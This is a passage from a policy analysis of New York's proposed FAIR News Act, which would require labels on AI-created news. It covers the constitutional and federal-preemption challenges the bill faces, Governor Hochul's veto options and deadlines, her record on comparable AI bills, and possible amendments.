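A small publisher outside New York might have a simpler defense, that the state's courts have no jurisdiction over it. In 2007 the Second Circuit held that a New York moving company couldn't sue an Iowa man in New York for defamation over comments on his website, even though New Yorkers could read them. New York has special jurisdiction rules for defamation, so a labeling case might come out differently. The defense might work for an Ohio high school sports newsletter, but it would be very unlikely to work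 for a national newspaper with thousands of New York subscribers.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Federal law currently threatens the label less than the First Amendment does. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of certain broadband funds. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, a point Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made repeatedly (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

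The task force could still take New York to court. The order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make AI developers or deployers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A publisher that uses a chatbot to write news is arguably a deployer, so the task force could make much the same argument as the newspapers.

The task force has a limited record so far. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, counted a dispute over Colorado's AI Act as the task force's first win. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. But Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The dispute therefore produced political pressure but no precedent that would help in New York.

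The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Washington Legal Foundation reported that in June this work was waiting for an overdue Commerce Department review. Such a standard would be aimed at companies like OpenAI and wouldn't obviously cover labels on newspaper articles.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law can implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's when the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this. Even if the commission is right, a truthful notice that AI wrote an article does not appear to conflict with a federal ban on deceiving consumers.

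Congress can override New York's law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone state rules for businesses and people who use AI, which should include newsrooms. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November that it also preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so Congress looks unlikely to pass a broader ban on state AI rules soon that would override New York's label.

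## The governor's choice and her record on similar AI bills

Hochul could veto the FAIR News Act, which would end the constitutional dispute before it reaches a court. She could also sign it unchanged, sign it in return for changes, or let it lapse. In the past year she has signed one similar bill, which requires AI labels in advertising, and vetoed another, which would have required accuracy warnings on AI systems.

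### Her options and the deadlines

After the legislature delivers a bill, the governor has ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays, according to City & State (2025). If the FAIR News Act reached her on Friday 18 December, she would have until Wednesday 30 December.

While the legislature is in session, a bill becomes law without the governor's signature if she doesn't act on it within ten days. After the legislature's final adjournment, a bill dies if she doesn't sign it within 30 days, which is known as a pocket veto. New York's legislature usually stays formally in session until the end of the year, although most members go home in June.

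If Hochul vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each house could override her. The FAIR News Act passed with more than that, but overrides are very rare in New York. The accuracy-warning bill also passed almost unanimously, and she vetoed it. If the veto stood, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill in January because the current two-year session is ending.

Lawmakers often try again after a veto. Hochul vetoed a health data privacy bill in 2025, and both houses passed a narrower version this year, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). But a second attempt doesn't always work. In November she vetoed a bill on wildlife-friendly gardens for the second time, repeating her earlier objection, Clark reported.

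The governor can't cross out words in an ordinary bill. If she wants changes, she usually negotiates a chapter amendment, which means she signs the bill as it passed and the legislature agrees to pass a second bill with the changes in the next session. The New York City Bar Association's *Governor Wraps Up Year-End Bill Actions* (2025) notes that she publishes an approval memo with a bill when such changes are coming.

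The FAIR News Act would take effect 60 days after the governor signed it, which leaves little time to pass the amendment. If she signed on 31 December and the legislature hadn't passed the amendment by 1 March, publishers would have to follow the original text until it did. The governor and legislature could avoid this by enacting the amendment early and including a later start date.

Less commonly, a governor lets the first bill lapse and signs a replacement. Hochul planned to do this with the medical aid in dying bill at the end of 2025.

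### How often she vetoes or changes bills

In 2025 Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed both houses, or 16%. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 228 that she either vetoed or negotiated changes to. She therefore negotiated changes to about 88 bills and did not change or veto nearly three-quarters of the total.

Those figures probably understate the risk to the FAIR News Act, because decisions on controversial bills tend to come late in the year. Hochul's first vetoes of 2026 came only in November, when she rejected about a third of the bills in one batch and negotiated chapter amendments for at least five others, according to Clark.

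The wait reveals little about Hochul's opinion of the bill. King (2026), in *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*, described the backlog in October as not uncommon. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* suggested in June that she might leave controversial AI bills until after the November election.

### The advertising law she signed

The best precedent for Hochul signing the bill is S.8420-A, which she signed on 11 December 2025. It requires a conspicuous disclosure in advertisements that use a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that looks like a person but doesn't depict a recognizable real one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026 and carries the same fines as the FAIR News Act.

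The two bills also share some supporters. SAG-AFTRA was among the advertising law's biggest backers, according to *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI* (Hughes, 2026). Schleuss of the NewsGuild-CWA told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that he found Hochul's support for that law encouraging.

But S.8420-A is much more carefully limited. It applies only when the advertiser actually knows that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. It exempts audio advertisements, translations, and promotions for films and other creative works made with the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Law to Make Advertisers Disclose AI Actors* (2025). Advertisers had 180 days to prepare, three times as long as news outlets would get. The FAIR News Act has no knowledge requirement and no exception for translations, which are among the hardest items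 to classify under it.

Advertising is also commercial speech, which states have more power to regulate than news. Hochul's signature therefore shows that she will accept AI labels on product advertisements, but not necessarily on newspaper articles.

### The accuracy warning she vetoed

The bill Hochul vetoed on 20 November, A.3411, would have made the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. It had the same definition of generative AI as the FAIR News Act. The fine would have been $1,000 for each user who didn't get the notice, down from $25,000 in the original bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026).

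Technology and financial companies lobbied for the veto. The American Fintech Council's August letter, *NY* (2026), objected to a "one-size-fits-all notice", a phrase that Hochul also used in her veto message. The phrase is too common to prove that she took it from the letter.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, complained that terms such as "consistently" and "inappropriate" were undefined, but the legislature had already removed both words from the bill. CCIA's better objections were that a displayed notice doesn't suit a system that only speaks and that people learn to ignore warnings they see constantly.

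In her message, Hochul said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI," but she rejected this bill and gave several reasons, which Campbell reported. Some of those reasons apply to the FAIR News Act more than others.

Hochul called the bill "inflexible" because it required notices on all generative AI systems regardless of context. The FAIR News Act is narrower, since it covers only news media and only items that AI substantially created. But within news, it is almost as inflexible. An automated traffic bulletin and an AI-written investigation would need the same notice, even if an editor had spent a week checking the investigation.

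**It covered artistic work.** Hochul objected that the warning would apply to expressive content that isn't meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act may have the same problem, because its definition of news media includes entertainment programming. The problem is less serious here because a statement that AI wrote a poem can be true, whereas a warning that the poem "may be inaccurate" makes little sense.

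**It might violate the First Amendment.** This reason applies more strongly to the FAIR News Act, which would put a notice at the top of a news story, than to A.3411, which would have put a general one on a software product's screen. In the news bill's favor, its notice states a fact about a particular item and doesn't warn that the item may be wrong. Still, a governor who thought the software notice was constitutionally risky would have trouble explaining why the news notice was safe.

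**It would be hard to apply.** Hochul also referred to "pragmatic challenges". A chatbot company could have complied with A.3411 by adding one permanent line to its screen, as ChatGPT already does, but under the FAIR News Act a news outlet would have to decide for each item how much AI had contributed and whether a person's edits qualified for copyright. The Act solves the problem CCIA raised about audio by allowing a spoken notice. Its copyright exemption should also keep labels rare enough that readers don't start ignoring them, unless publishers label everything to be safe.

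Signing the FAIR News Act unchanged would therefore be hard to reconcile with the November veto. A chapter amendment could address three of the four reasons fairly well, but it couldn't remove the constitutional risk, because any version of the bill would still require publishers to print a notice.

Vanel, the Assembly sponsor of A.3411, hopes to negotiate a compromise with Hochul next year. He told Campbell that he hoped they agreed some form of disclosure was important, even if they disagreed about how to do it.

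### How she rewrote the RAISE Act

Hochul's handling of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how much she can change a bill through a chapter amendment. The act regulates developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, but it didn't reach her until 9 December. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that she had proposed replacing key provisions with language close to that of a new California law. She signed the bill on 19 December after reaching a deal with lawmakers.

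In her approval message, Governor Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", Berman and Oberfield (2025) report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. They thought her changes had considerably reduced the bill's reach. The deal also added a new state office to register AI developers and collect fees from them.

Hochul's complaint about specificity applies well to the FAIR News Act, which does not define "substantially." Her speed on the RAISE Act, which she signed ten days after it was delivered, is encouraging for the bill's supporters. But she had California's law to copy for that act, and no state has a comparable law on AI in news. The nearest model is Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which relies on editorial responsibility instead of copyright.

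The RAISE Act also had less sympathetic opponents, mostly technology companies. The FAIR News Act's opponents include the newspapers and stations that cover the governor. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) said she had long tried to balance policies backed by groups such as unions with those backed by industry. Unions support this bill, while the news industry opposes it.

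### Her own plan for labeling AI content

In January 2026 Hochul proposed a different way to identify AI content. Her budget would have required companies that make generative AI systems to attach origin data to their output, recording that AI had made or changed it, which company's system did so, and when. Large online platforms would have had to preserve the data, and the AI companies to provide a free tool for reading it. A second proposal would have required similar data on deceptive political content.

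The Senate kept the governor's general plan but made it stricter, and the Assembly left it out of its budget proposal, according to The Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026). Both houses omitted her political proposal. The budget passed on 27 May, 57 days late. The general plan doesn't seem to have survived, since the legislature passed a separate bill on origin data, the Stop Deepfakes Act, in the same session. That bill passed 60 to 1 in the Senate and 141 to 0 in the Assembly.

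Hochul's plan suggests she would rather regulate AI companies and platforms than publishers. It dealt with images, audio and video, so it would have done little to identify AI-written articles. It also exempted websites that carry no user-generated content, which would include a news site without a comment section. Companies would have had 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and many of their duties applied only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". The FAIR News Act has neither protection.

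### Amendments that could answer the objections

Several changes to the FAIR News Act could be adapted from existing laws, Hochul's own proposals or the Senate debate:

| Objection | Possible amendment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially" is undefined | Require a label only if AI produced more than half of the published words, images or sound | Fahy's answer in the Senate debate |
| A station may not know that a supplier used AI | Penalize only outlets that knew, or should have known | The advertising law, which requires actual knowledge |
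| The copyright exemption is hard to apply | Exempt text that an editor has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for | The EU's Article 50(4) |
| The attorney general could search through newsrooms | Require specific evidence of a violation before any subpoena, and exclude unpublished reporting | The shield law's test for unpublished news |
| An honest mistake can bring a fine | Give outlets 30 days to add a missing label | Hochul's budget proposal |
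| Comedy and drama may need labels | Remove "entertainment" from the definition of news media | Hochul's objection to A.3411 |

Most of these changes have drawbacks. If the threshold were half the words, a 600-word story with 350 words from a chatbot would need a label, and one with 250 wouldn't. That rule is clear, but a publisher could avoid labeling the first story by adding 101 human-written words. The definition would also need a separate rule for translations.

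Limiting subpoenas would protect honest newsrooms but make it harder to prove a case against a content farm that hides how it works. The 30-day correction period seems the easiest to justify, because readers would still get the label and a publisher that made a mistake would avoid a fine. A site that repeatedly broke the rule could lose the correction period.

Replacing the copyright exemption would change the bill most. Editors would no longer need to understand copyright law, and careful fact-checking would count toward an exemption. But the state would have to judge whether an editor had really reviewed a story, which is the kind of intrusion publishers already fear.

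Few of these amendments seem to have public backers. Schellmann, Calvert and Purnell criticized the word "substantially", apparently without offering a replacement. Kennedy, quoted by Calvert, complains that the attorney general could investigate "how news stories are gathered and reported", but her association opposes the whole bill. A knowledge requirement would answer the New York State Broadcasters Association's objection that a station could be liable for AI use it knew nothing about, but that association also opposes the whole bill. The main groups have publicly asked Hochul either to sign the FAIR News Act or to veto it.

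Private negotiations could still be under way. Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act became public only about a week before she signed it.

### Similar bills in other states

The R Street Institute noted in October that no other state has a law on how newsrooms may use AI. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative reported in July that New York's bill had advanced further than any other state legislation on AI in news media. New York's lawmakers based the Stop Deepfakes Act on California's AI transparency law, which covers origin data from AI systems, not labels chosen by editors.

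New York could therefore become the model for other states. Some critics worry most about states whose officials are more hostile to the press, where an attorney general could use the same subpoena power against a newspaper that had investigated the governor. A chapter amendment limiting that power would matter beyond New York if other legislatures copied the bill.
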